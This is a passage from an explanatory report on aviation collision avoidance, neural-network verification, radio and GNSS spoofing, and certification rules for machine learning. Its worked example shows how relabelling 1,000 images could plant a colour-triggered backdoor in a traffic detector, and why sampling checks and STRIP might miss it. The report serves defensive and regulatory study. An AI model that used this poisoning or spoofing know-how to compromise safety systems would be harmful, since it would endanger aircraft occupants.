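If both aircraft have TCAS, the one with the lower transponder address chooses first whether to climb or descend, and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cut the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft had it, and about 62 when both had it and both crews followed its advisories. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted its TCAS advisory.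 Procedures now give an advisory priority over the controller's instructions, even if the advisory is false, and controllers stop giving separation instructions to a crew that reports one.

### A table too large for the aircraft

TCAS follows hand-written rules, which engineers find hard to adjust because a small change can have effects they did not foresee. It also issues too many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace. ACAS X replaces the rules with a table that scores each possible advisory in each situation, and it issues the advisory with the best score.

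Engineers calculate the table by working backwards from the moment of closest approach. If s is a situation and a is an advisory, the value of the situation is

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ].

R is a penalty, large for a collision and small for disturbing the crew. P is the probability that situation s′ follows, given how pilots respond and how the other aircraft might move. The calculation starts at the closest approach, where the values are known, and works backward one step at a time through the last minute or so. The bracketed numbers are the scores that go into the table.

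ACAS Xa replaces TCAS on airliners and gives the same vertical advisories. ACAS Xu is for drones, which often climb too slowly to rely on vertical advice alone, so it also advises turns. Its turning logic needs seven quantities: the distance, bearing and relative heading of the other aircraft, both speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

A table indexed by seven quantities is very large. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put the raw output at hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers thinned the turning table by a factor of about 180, it exceeded 2 GB, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks, which take up only a few megabytes, to reproduce the table's scores.

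Replacing the ACAS Xu tables with neural networks is still a research proposal. The published standard specifies tables and prescribes the logic down to the program code, so a manufacturer could not simply substitute a network. But the networks are unusually well suited to formal verification because they are small, have few inputs and imitate a table that defines the right answer.

### Proving what a network will advise

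In 2017 a team at Stanford published Reluplex, a program that proves statements about neural networks, and tried it on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu. Each network covered one combination of previous advisory and time until the loss of vertical separation. Each had five inputs and 300 ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

The team checked ten properties. One was that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the stated range, including untested ones. It proved many of the properties, found inputs that violated others, and ran out of time on one. Some checks took more than a day.

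The idea is easier to see in a network with two units. Let h be the intruder's height above the aircraft, in hundreds of feet. The two units compute

u₁ = max(0, h − 1) and u₂ = max(0, h − 3).

The score for "descend" is u₁, the score for "no advisory" is 2u₂, and the network chooses the option with the higher score. Suppose a developer wants to prove that the network always advises a descent when the intruder is 200 to 400 feet above, so that h lies between 2 and 4. Interval arithmetic calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit can take over the whole range, whereas testing individual heights would always leave gaps.

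| Range of h | u₁ | u₂ | "Descend" | "No advisory" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | Undecided |
| 2 to 3.4 | 1 to 2.4 | 0 to 0.4 | 1 to 2.4 | 0 to 0.8 | Always "descend" |
| 3.4 to 4 | 2.4 to 3 | 0.4 to 1 | 2.4 to 3 | 0.8 to 2 | Always "descend" |

The first attempt at a proof fails because the lowest "descend" score, 1, is below the highest "no advisory" score, 2. These scores occur at different heights, but the method doesn't account for this because it tracks each unit separately. After the developer splits the range at 340 feet, the lowest "descend" score in each part is above the highest "no advisory" score in that part, so the advisory cannot change between 200 and 400 feet. Above 500 feet the toy network does switch to "no advisory", so splitting the range could not produce a proof there.

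Verifying a real network is harder because each ReLU unit is either on or off, so 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex considers both cases for a unit only when necessary. Later tools combine tighter intervals with selective cutting. The symbolic-interval method from 2018 was on average about 200 times faster than Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks, and current tools answer most of the original questions in seconds. They can also verify image networks with millions of weights if the permitted change to the image is small.

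Christensen and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which no tool was both complete (always reaching a yes or a no) and able to handle large networks. Proving something about a single decision also does not show that the aircraft will miss each other. Other researchers have therefore proved properties of whole encounters, following both aircraft from one advisory to the next. These proofs must assume limits on how the intruder aircraft can move and how quickly the pilot responds.

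### A safety net made of exceptions

Ten properties cover only part of what the original table specifies. To cover the rest, engineers build a safety net. They run the network on each situation in the table and store the correct answer wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the computer checks this list of exceptions first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built safety nets for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They trained the networks on every entry in the tables. Overfitting, normally a problem, did no harm because the networks only had to memorise a finite list.

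| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and exceptions together | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The vertical system has about 36 million entries, so an error rate of 2.23% leaves about 800,000 exceptions, which take up more than 99% of its memory. A more compact storage format could shrink the system to an estimated 20 MiB. Both systems took under 60 microseconds to produce an answer on a workstation, and ACAS X needs only one answer per second.

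The "100% correct" guarantee applies only to the situations listed in the table. Real measurements fall between those entries, and the software rounds each one to the nearest entry. The turning table has 41 values for the bearing. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 10,000 feet away, that is a sideways shift of nearly 800 feet. The standard ACAS X logic blends neighbouring entries, which makes the jumps between them less abrupt. An earlier safety net, from 2021, covered the space between entries, but only for one value of the time and one pair of speeds.

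The simplified turning system also assumes both aircraft fly at a constant 200 feet per second. A table for the full range of speeds would have about 1.2 billion entries per network, and Christensen and colleagues warn that a production safety net would be considerably larger than theirs. Within those limits the approach is convincing, because engineers can check the finished system against every entry in its specification. Most learned components, including runway detectors, lack a specification that allows this.

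### Aircraft that do not exist

The toy proof shows that the network advises a descent if an intruder is 200 to 400 feet above. An attacker who sends false replies from a position 300 feet above can therefore make the network advise a descent when no intruder is there. The network still meets its specification, and a safety net would give the same advice, since the table entry for that situation is also "descend". Ghazanfari and colleagues point out that ACAS X inherits this weakness from TCAS because both rely on transponder signals that carry no proof of origin.

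In *On a Collision Course*, Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024) demonstrated such attacks on TCAS wirelessly in the laboratory. They used certified equipment of the kind that airliners carry, according to the University of Genoa's *Serious vulnerabilities discovered in the anti-collision system of airliners*. In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued an advisory on the attacks, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, which describes two weaknesses.

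An attacker can use the first vulnerability to make false aircraft appear on the display and possibly trigger resolution advisories. CISA lists no mitigation for it. An attacker who impersonates a ground station can use the second to turn resolution advisories off. Airlines can fix this one by installing ACAS X or a transponder that meets a newer standard, DO-181F. CISA knew of no attacks in the field and judged them unlikely outside a laboratory because they require very specific conditions. The attacker must also be within radio range. A false reply has to arrive within a few microseconds of when a real one would, so the attack needs unusually fast equipment.

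Turning the advisories off would probably do little harm by itself. The aircraft would then resemble one without TCAS, so its protection against another equipped aircraft would fall from a factor of about 62 to about 8. The risk of collision would rise roughly eightfold, but only from less than one in 100 million per hour. The attacker would also need another aircraft on a conflicting course at the right moment.

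A false advisory can affect a flight immediately. Ghazanfari and colleagues cite simulations that fed false aircraft to standard ACAS X code in real traffic patterns. The false aircraft triggered an advisory in about 44% of encounters, and in nearly 79% when the targeted aircraft was between 2,350 and 13,300 feet above the ground. The average change of altitude was about 590 feet, which is more than half the 1,000 feet that commonly separates airliners flying above one another in cruise. A collision would still require another aircraft to be in the way and its crew not to respond to their own advisory.

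Radio interference has already set off false advisories, apparently by accident. In early March 2025, five weeks after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, crews approaching the airport received warnings about aircraft that were not there. House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025), citing an FAA briefing, reported ten resolution advisories and three abandoned landings. The affected aircraft included commercial and Coast Guard flights.

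At a Senate hearing that month, Senator Ted Cruz blamed counter-drone tests by the Secret Service and the Navy that used the same radio band as TCAS, despite an earlier warning from the FAA. The FAA's acting administrator confirmed this, according to DroneXL's *Counter-drone tests trigger false collision warnings* (2025). FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports the Secret Service's denial. But the FAA analyzed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the system for a particular frequency range with filters, and concluded that the Secret Service had operated it outside those limits and without the required notice.

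The FAA's technical finding seems more reliable than the denial, though House members were still asking in their letter whether the system had been switched on for a test or against a suspected drone. Nobody seems to have intended to create false aircraft, so the incident is weak evidence about attackers' plans. It is still strong evidence that a transmitter on the ground can trigger TCAS advisories outside a laboratory. The crews treated the warnings as real, as their procedures require.

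### False satellite positions

Spoofing of satellite navigation is much more common. Aircraft receivers calculate their position and the time from satellite signals that are very weak when they arrive. A jammer drowns these signals out, and a spoofer replaces them with false ones. Armed forces use both to defend against drones and missiles, which also affects nearby airliners. The airline association IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) names military forces as the most significant source of deliberate interference with civil flights.

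About 900 flights a day are affected, according to Benoit Figuet, a Zurich researcher who runs a tracking service and is quoted in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026). IATA's data, which mainly capture lost signals, show 28 losses of GPS per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56 in 2024 and 57 in 2025. Losses may be levelling off, but spoofing is still growing. Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026) says spoofing incidents rose 193% between 2023 and 2025, compared with 67% for jamming.

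Incident reports miss most of these events. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), a summary of an Aviation Week article, gives EASA's count for 2025 as about 6,000 spoofing incidents, a quarter of them during approach. It also gives an estimate that the real number is 50 times higher, or about 800 a day. This roughly matches Figuet's figure, although his also includes jamming. Slides from a workshop held by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO (2026), show that pilots reported between 2.6% and 8.1% of detected interference in the six months to May 2026.

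Terrain warning systems are among those most often disturbed. The warning computer compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground. If a spoofer moves the calculated position from the sea to a mountain range, the computer may call "Pull up" while the aircraft is at a safe height. IATA also lists the opposite failure, in which high ground produces no warning. This is more dangerous because the crew has no reason to suspect anything.

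A false terrain warning can create a risk of collision. EASA (2026) asks airlines to report "uncoordinated high-rate climbs", in which a crew responds to a false warning by climbing through airspace the controller has not cleared. TCAS would then be the main protection, but IATA lists the loss of TCAS among the possible effects of the same interference. Navigation, terrain warnings and position reports can fail together because they share a receiver, a common-mode failure.

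False positions also reach other aircraft, because most airliners broadcast their satellite-derived position to controllers and nearby aircraft in a format called ADS-B. If a spoofer gives every receiver in an area the same false position, aircraft many kilometres apart broadcast the same position, and a collision avoidance system that relied on the broadcasts alone would calculate a distance of zero between them. ACAS X therefore has to query an aircraft's transponder to check its ADS-B position before using that position to issue an advisory. The distance measured from the reply does not depend on satellites, so the check should expose the error. The simplified systems in the safety-net study assume that every aircraft broadcasts ADS-B, so a real version would need to make this check before passing positions to the network.

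### Defences on today's fleet

The table compares the main defences and whether airliners have them today.

| Defence | What it protects against | Available on airliners |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X or a DO-181F transponder | An attacker turning advisories off | Yes, as an upgrade |
| Querying an aircraft to confirm its ADS-B position | False broadcast positions | Yes |
| Inertial sensors and ground-based radio beacons | False satellite positions | Yes, where the beacons still operate |
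| Crew procedures | Some false warnings | Yes |
| Checks on signal strength, direction and movement | False transponder replies | Mostly research |
| Authenticated transponder replies | False transponder replies | No |
| Safety net | Errors by a neural network | No, research only |

Authentication would be the most direct defense against false aircraft. Each transponder would attach a cryptographic code that an outsider could not produce. If the code depended on the particular query, replaying a recorded reply would fail. An attacker could still relay a fresh reply, but the delay would make the aircraft seem farther away, and a false advisory usually requires one that seems close.

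Crews could not safely ignore replies without a code until every aircraft had the new equipment, because such a reply might come from a real but older aircraft. TCAS also uses Mode S replies, which are at most 112 bits long and leave little room for a code. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe the lack of authentication as the foremost gap, and propose designing lightweight codes together with the collision avoidance logic. For satellite signals, IATA points to receivers that use several frequencies and satellite systems, but these are still in development.

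Plausibility checks need no cooperation from other aircraft. A signal's power falls with the square of distance, so a transmitter 20 km away that imitates an aircraft 2 km away needs 100 times that aircraft's power. An attacker who knows the distance can supply it. Direction is harder to fake with a single transmitter, because a false aircraft that should cross from left to right will keep appearing in the transmitter's direction. But TCAS measures bearing poorly, so a strict check would reject some real aircraft. If a check wrongly suppressed one real threat for every thousand it examined, it might cause more deaths than it prevented, since no such attack has yet been reported.

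A checking system might also watch for tracks that appear suddenly at close range or accelerate in ways no aircraft can. These checks stop crude attacks, but a patient attacker could start the false aircraft far away and move it realistically. The track would then pass, just as a consistent false runway would pass the camera monitor. Insulin pumps have the same problem when they receive believable false glucose readings.

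Independent sensors provide a stronger check, provided they really are independent. Much of what a controller sees comes from secondary radar, which also relies on transponder replies, so a false aircraft could appear on the controller's screen too. Primary radar detects echoes from the aircraft itself, so it would not show a false one. Several ground stations can also time the arrival of one reply and calculate where the transmitter is, but that result does not reach TCAS. ACAS X can accept radar and camera tracks, mainly so that drones can avoid aircraft without transponders. An aircraft with such a sensor could check whether there is an object where a transponder signal indicates one, though failing to detect one proves little in cloud or at long range.

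Crews can check for satellite spoofing with independent instruments already on board, comparing the satellite position with inertial sensors and ground beacons. In November 2025 spoofed signals disrupted satellite-guided approaches to one runway in Delhi. Crews switched to contingency procedures, and runways with conventional ground equipment were unaffected, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt confirms spoofing across major airports, says no impact on flights* (2025). A year later, about fifty aircraft lost reliable GPS over the Netherlands for some twenty minutes, probably because of jamming. Seven bound for Schiphol reported problems and landed safely using other systems, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). These outcomes depend on airports keeping equipment that satellite navigation was expected to replace, and EASA asks air traffic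 services to keep it running.

Crew procedures are harder to get right, because a procedure that makes pilots doubt false warnings may also make them doubt real ones. It is fairly clear that pilots should obey a TCAS advisory and report the event afterwards. Obeying a false advisory usually loses a few hundred feet of separation for a short time, while ignoring a real one may lead to a collision, and pilots cannot look for the other aircraft in cloud or at night. Airlines still need to limit false advisories, since crews who receive too many have sometimes switched TCAS to a mode that gives traffic alerts but no instructions.

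Crews can use more judgement with terrain warnings. A crew at 35,000 feet can safely conclude that "Pull up" is false, and pilots in affected regions sometimes silence the warning. Captain Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation, told Hunt that the false warnings are "becoming normalized". The risk comes later in the flight. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often took more than half an hour to recover after interference, and the GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) warned that a receiver can appear normal while still holding false data. An aircraft can therefore leave the affected area and begin its descent towards high ground with the wrong position on its terrain computer, or with the warning still switched off.

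## How aviation authorities assess attacks on AI

An aircraft maker seeking approval for a new system has to present evidence that it is safe and secure. Standards committees wrote the rules for both with hand-written software in mind, and authorities are now adding rules for machine-learning components. Most of these additions are still drafts, and the security rules are less developed than the safety rules.

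### Safety levels and security levels

The main safety standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA publishes jointly with its European counterpart EUROCAE (as ED-12C). A developer must meet 26 objectives at development assurance level D, 62 at C, 69 at B and 71 at A. Many of these require the developer to trace requirements to code and code to tests. One objective at level C is that the tests run every statement in the program. A handful of images can do this for a neural network that processes images, because its program multiplies and adds in much the same order for every image. This kind of test does not examine the weights, which contain what the network has learned.

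EASA added security to its certification rules in 2020. CS 25.1319, the paragraph for large aeroplanes, requires the manufacturer to protect the aircraft against "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions", and helicopters have equivalent paragraphs. RTCA and EUROCAE again supply the method, with the process set out in DO-326A (ED-202A) and the techniques in DO-356A (ED-203A).

A security assessor lists the ways an attacker could reach a system and rates the worst result of each on the scale that safety engineers use, from minor to catastrophic. The assessor then rates how hard each attack would be, given the access, knowledge and equipment it requires and the protections in place. The worse the result, the harder the attack has to be before the authority accepts the risk. A safety engineer would calculate how often the result occurs, but for an attack that would require estimating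 how often someone decides to attack.

Suppose an attacker wants to replace the weights of a network that detects other aircraft, and missing one would be a major failure. If the unit accepts any file from a memory card, anyone with a few minutes in an unlocked hangar could replace the weights, and the authority should reject the design. If the maker then adds a cryptographic signature check, the attacker also needs the maker's signing key. That may be enough protection when the worst outcome is a major failure. If the same network steered the aircraft, the assessor would probably want another safeguard in addition to the signature check.

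The signature check itself needs evidence that it works, and the security assurance level (SAL) determines how much. *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), a paper by the Aerospace Industries Association, the American manufacturers' trade body, describes SAL 3 as the strictest level, which protects against the more severe results. Part of the evidence comes from what DO-356A calls refutation, in which testers try to defeat the protection rather than confirm that it works.

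An attack's difficulty rating goes out of date when someone publishes an easier way to carry it out. EASA expects this to happen faster with machine-learning components than with standard aviation technology, because no known defence works in all cases. It therefore wants designers to assume that an unforeseen attack will succeed and to make the system fail safely when it does.

The rule's wording also leaves a gap. According to Jones Day's *New FAA Regulations Target Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in Aircraft Design* (2024), a law firm's summary, the rule defines the threat as human action that could affect the aircraft through unauthorised access to, or use, disruption or modification of, information or system interfaces. DO-326A's definition expressly excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. Painting false markings on a helicopter pad involves no contact with an electronic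 system, so a manufacturer could argue that the security assessment need not cover it. The FAA's safety guidance also excludes sabotage. A regulator might answer that the aircraft's camera turns the paint into data, but neither set of rules settles the question.

### Part-IS and the missing American rule

CS 25.1319 applies to products. Europe also regulates the information security of the organisations that make and operate them, under two regulations known together as Part-IS. Design and production organisations and airports have had to comply since 16 October 2025. Airlines, maintenance firms, flight schools, air traffic services and the authorities themselves, including EASA, have had to comply since 22 February 2026 (Akyurek 2026, in *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*).

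Each organisation must run an information security management system. It must assess risks that could affect safety, name the managers responsible, detect and report incidents, and consider its suppliers. An organisation that fails to comply can lose its approval or pay a fine of up to 4% of its annual income. For now, an organisation only needs to have a suitable system documented. Under EASA's guidance, it has a further 18 months, until August 2027, to show that the system works in practice.

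Security at the developer matters more for learned components than for ordinary software, because an attacker can do the damage there years before the first flight. EASA gives data poisoning during development as an example of a risk that organisations must manage under Part-IS.

The United States has no general rule equivalent to CS 25.1319. Instead, the FAA attaches special conditions on security to individual approvals, as in its *Special Conditions* for a digital system that Universal Avionics installs on airliners. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) proposed replacing this practice with a standing rule for large aeroplanes, engines and propellers. According to Jones Day, the rule would require applicants to assess the risks of electronic attack, plan how to control them, and keep the protections working after approval.

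The manufacturers had expected the rule in 2024. By June 2026 the FAA had not yet sent a final version to the White House budget office for review, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows security regulation. The latest special conditions were less extensive than the proposed rule, according to the same post. The rule will not apply to light aeroplanes, the market for PilotEye.

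### A standard for honest mistakes

In 2019 EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, set up a joint committee (EUROCAE's WG-114 and SAE's G-34) to write a standard for machine learning in aviation. The committee first reviewed the problem in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), which outlined what a new standard would need. The standard will be numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983.

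In February 2024 the Aerospace Industries Association warned that drafts of the standard protected against unintended errors but did not consider deliberate attacks. The warning came from security specialists at GE Aerospace, Boeing, Honeywell and Northrop Grumman, which would have to use the standard. They pointed out that even a nearly flawless program can be at risk through its training data and the computers used for training. Existing guidance offered no protection against data poisoning. It also did not address extraction, in which an attacker copies a deployed model to study it, or bypassing, in which an attacker arranges conditions so that the system never consults the model.

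The association found that the rules for AI used on the ground were even weaker. No security standard accompanied DO-278A, the version of DO-178C for air traffic software. Some AI would also do work that people do now, such as inspecting an engine. Regulators control that work by licensing the person, so there is no certified program for the AI to replace.

The association wanted security guidance in the first issue of the standard. Without that guidance, an applicant might be unable to show that a learned component was secure. The authority could then not approve the component, which would delay the industry's products.

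The committee has done part of what the association asked. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a full draft of the standard from 1 August to mid-September 2025. At an FAA meeting in September, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but the standard does not appear to have been published yet. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page also lists a separate draft report assessing "information security concerns" for AI-based systems, due by the end of 2026.

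A separate report is progress, since the committee now treats attacks as part of its job. But the report assesses concerns and sets no requirements for applicants. The committee's work on safety likewise began with a statement of concerns, in 2021, and a draft standard followed four years later. If security takes as long, the first certified cameras will be in service well before there is a standard that covers attacks on them. Until then, approvals will depend on what each authority asks for in each project.

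### Learning assurance

EASA has been the most specific about what it will ask for. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, contains more than a hundred objectives for systems that assist people or work with them. The paper is guidance, not law, but EASA can include the objectives in the conditions for a particular project.

The paper centers on learning assurance, EASA's term for evidence that a model's data, training and testing are sound. Engineers usually draw ordinary development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests of larger and larger pieces. EASA and Daedalean developed a W-shaped version in a study of visual landing guidance. Developers write requirements for the data, collect and label it, train the model and verify it. They then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because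 the conversion can change the answers, for example by storing the weights with fewer digits. The last step is an independent check of the data and training, and a comparison of the result with the original requirements.

Much of this is about whether the model will do as well in service as it did in testing. EASA suggests bounding the difference, which it calls the generalisation gap:

error in service ≤ error on the developer's data + generalisation gap.

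By a standard inequality, if N test images are independent, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than g is at most e^(−2Ng²). Keeping that chance to 5% for a g of 0.001 takes about 1.5 million images, or fewer if the model makes almost no errors. EASA notes that such errors are averages. Because the bound also concerns an average over test data, it does not cover images that an attacker chooses.

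The same difficulty affects redundancy. When a design depends on two independent components, EASA suggests checking that their errors are uncorrelated. Two detectors could pass that check on ordinary images because they miss different aircraft in haze, but still both fail on an image made to fool them.

### EASA's security objectives

Three of the objectives deal with attacks. The applicant should identify the security risks specific to using machine learning (IS-01), document how it will reduce them (IS-02), and verify that the protections work (IS-03). EASA suggests considering evasion and poisoning, as well as "oracle" attacks, in which an attacker queries a model to learn from its answers. EASA warns against treating oracle attacks as mere theft of trade secrets. For organisations, it adds denial of service, including the sponge inputs that slow a model down.

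The SAL determines whether the applicant must meet each of these objectives with independent checking, must meet it without independent checking, or can negotiate with the authority over whether to meet it.

When a developer cannot fully explain or verify a network, EASA's paper allows a safety net or a monitor to cover the remaining risk. It does not allow this for security, so a developer cannot use a backup system to make up for a poor assessment of attacks. This seems right, because a safety net protects only against the failures its designers thought of, and they are supposed to think of attacks during the security assessment.

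EASA describes evasion as finding small perturbations of the input that cause large changes in the output. A painted patch or a bright light is a large perturbation, so on a narrow reading objective IS-01 misses the attacks that someone outside the aircraft could most easily carry out. The objective is broader than this description, and an inspector could insist on covering such attacks, but it would be better if the text included them explicitly.

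EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03 of its guidance in June, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. It also covers Level 3 systems, for flights where the responsible person is elsewhere or absent. Nobody on such a flight can check a warning by looking out of the window, so the evidence that these systems resist attacks has to be stronger. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a Spanish flight school, as saying that EASA expects no approvals at this level before 2035.

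### From guidance to regulation

EASA started turning the guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published the proposal NPA 2025-07. It covers data-driven systems that assist people or work with them. EASA says the proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems include cybersecurity. EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be. It also bars safety-related systems from learning in service, so developers would have to retrain them on the ground and put each new version through a controlled change process.

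The ban on learning in service also improves security. A model that kept learning from its own camera could learn errors from things an attacker put in front of it. To teach errors to a frozen model, an attacker has to reach the developer's data or wait for the next update.

Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not published its responses in September, according to AVweb. A second proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026, will connect the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. Until it does, the framework has no direct effect on an approval. The terms of reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* list Part-IS among the regulations that may change, so its security requirements for organisations could come to mention AI directly.

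The deadline behind this work has also moved. In June 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI built into products to 2 August 2028, according to *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026). EASA now has more time, but is also under less pressure to finish quickly.

### The FAA's position

The FAA has published less. The draft of its AI roadmap that the Aerospace Industries Association reviewed in early 2024 restricted AI to low-risk uses at first and told designers to plan for the AI to fail, but did not specifically address cybersecurity.

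*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a research report published in June 2026, covers work done between 2021 and 2024. It evaluates existing ways of verifying learned components. It also examines run-time assurance, in which a monitor supervises the component in flight, and contingency management, the plan for what the aircraft does when something goes wrong. It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI.

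The recommendation implies that current processes are not enough. The report addresses the uncertainty that arises when a model lacks the knowledge to answer, but a network with a backdoor can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

### One poisoned training set

This example shows how the European rules would deal with an attack. A developer training a traffic detector on a million images pays a contractor to label them. Someone at the contractor deletes the labels from 1,000 images, all showing aircraft painted in one unusual colour. The network may then learn to ignore aircraft of that colour, which stays visible at distances where finer patterns blur.

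The table follows the attack through the process.

| Stage | Rule or guidance | Evidence the developer needs | Likely effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the organisation | Part-IS | A risk assessment that includes suppliers and access to data | Could prevent it |
| Setting data requirements | EASA objective DA-04 | Records of where each image came from and how it was protected | Exposes later changes, but not labels that arrived wrong |
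| Labelling | EASA objective DM-02 | Checks that labels meet the required quality | Best chance of finding it |
| Security assessment | DO-326A and EASA's IS-01 to IS-03 | Poisoning listed as a threat, with tested protections | Depends on the tests |
| Verifying the model | EASA's learning assurance | Error rates on independent images | Probably none |
| Service | EASA's continuous safety assessment | Flight recordings and incident reports | Reveals it late, if at all |

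The labels are the best place to look. If reviewers check 1,000 images at random, they have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing at least one altered image. Checking 3,000 images, or 0.3% of the data, raises the chance to 95%. If the attacker altered 100 images instead of 1,000, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 for a 95% chance, although so few altered images might not affect what the network learns.

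A reviewer can find a deleted label without recognising an attack. If 1% of all labels contain honest mistakes, a sample of 3,000 would contain about 30 honest mistakes and three deliberate ones, and a reviewer who corrected them one at a time would see nothing odd. To recognise the attack, someone has to check what the mistakes have in common. EASA's objective concerns the quality of the labels, and a data set with three extra errors in 3,000 labels could easily pass.

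A digital fingerprint of each file would show whether anyone changed it after delivery, but here the files were already wrong when they were delivered. EASA also lets developers who use outside data choose a later point in the process as the data's "origin", provided they clarify how the source was managed before then. For images from the internet, the documented history might begin with the download. This is practical, since nobody can trace every public photograph, but it leaves out the period when an outsider could most easily interfere.

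For the security assessment, EASA names STRIP, the image-overlay test for backdoors, as a possible check for poisoning before a model enters service. STRIP examines one input at a time, so it can't detect the backdoor unless the test team has a picture of an aircraft in the colour chosen as the trigger. Running it on the training images would make more sense, because a poisoned training set is certain to contain the altered ones.

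Tests on independent images would probably give normal results, because if one aircraft in 10,000 has that colour, missing all of them adds 0.01 percentage points to the miss rate. A monitor that checks whether the camera is working within its operational design domain would not raise an alert either, because an oddly painted aircraft on a clear day is well within that domain.

Once the system is in service, the developer should record data and watch for falling performance. But an aircraft that the system misses doesn't appear on the display, so the developer learns of the failure only if a pilot reports a near miss or someone compares the recordings with another source, such as transponder data. EASA requires developers to keep versions of the data and the model under control, so investigators could then trace the failure to the contractor and find every other product trained on the same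 images.

A pre-trained network bought from an outside supplier would be harder to deal with. EASA wants an analysis of its unused functions and a plan to deactivate them. That works for a software library, where an engineer can delete a routine. But a backdoor in a neural network is spread over the same weights the network uses for its normal task, and no one can list it as a function without already knowing the trigger.

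The law requires only the first of these steps and the part of the security assessment that comes from the certification rules. The rest is EASA guidance. An American developer would have neither Part-IS nor the Concept Paper to follow, and the definition of electronic attack might not cover an attacker who posts misleading pictures on a public website, because that attacker has accessed nothing without permission.

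### How much evidence to demand

Nearly everyone involved accepts that the evidence should be proportionate to the risk, but they disagree about what this means in practice. The Aerospace Industries Association wants assurance levels, modeled on DALs and SALs, for the AI-specific parts of the job, including the protection of training data. It cites cost, and also argues that staff who have to treat trivial risks as serious become complacent about both.

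In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) made a similar case, arguing that effort should depend on the safety risk and on how far people rely on the system. A software tool needs no approval of its own if somebody independently checks everything it produces. For example, faults in a program that labels training images do not matter much if people check every label, but if they check only a sample, the program could give attackers another way to poison the data. EASA also wants room for what it calls "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*.

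The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is warier than EASA. It told Halldale that AI should meet the same standards as any other aircraft system and that the label "AI" does not justify less control. It considers systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can follow how they work. Taken literally, this would exclude almost any neural network that reads a camera image. EASA's approach is to accept some opacity and add monitoring and a backup, which is more practical, though the backup does not make up for weak security.

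The proportionate approach looks right for a traffic display in a light aircraft with a pilot. There are no known attacks on such displays, and the pilot can check each warning. Demanding evidence at level A would probably lead to deaths, because pilots would have no help in spotting gliders without transponders during the delay.

Severity is a poor guide to the risk from attacks, because safety engineers rate a failure by its effect on one aircraft. This works for a part that wears out at different times on different aircraft, but not for a backdoor present in every copy of a model. The security level also does not reflect whether an attacker can buy a ground product that uses the same neural network and practise on it for months.

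Requiring a few low-effort measures at every SAL would be a better way to allow for this than raising every SAL, which would defeat the purpose of having levels. EASA's notes would let developers of low-criticality systems relax the separation between training and test data, and the same could happen to records of where the data came from. Those records take little work to keep while a team is collecting its images, but no one can reconstruct them afterwards. A level D detector may also provide the data for a later one at level B.

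## Altered medical scans

A CT or MRI scan reaches the doctor as a computer file. An attacker who changes that file can cause a wrong diagnosis without altering any model's training data or weights. Radiologists and detection programs work from the same file, so a realistic alteration can fool both.

### From the scanner to the radiologist

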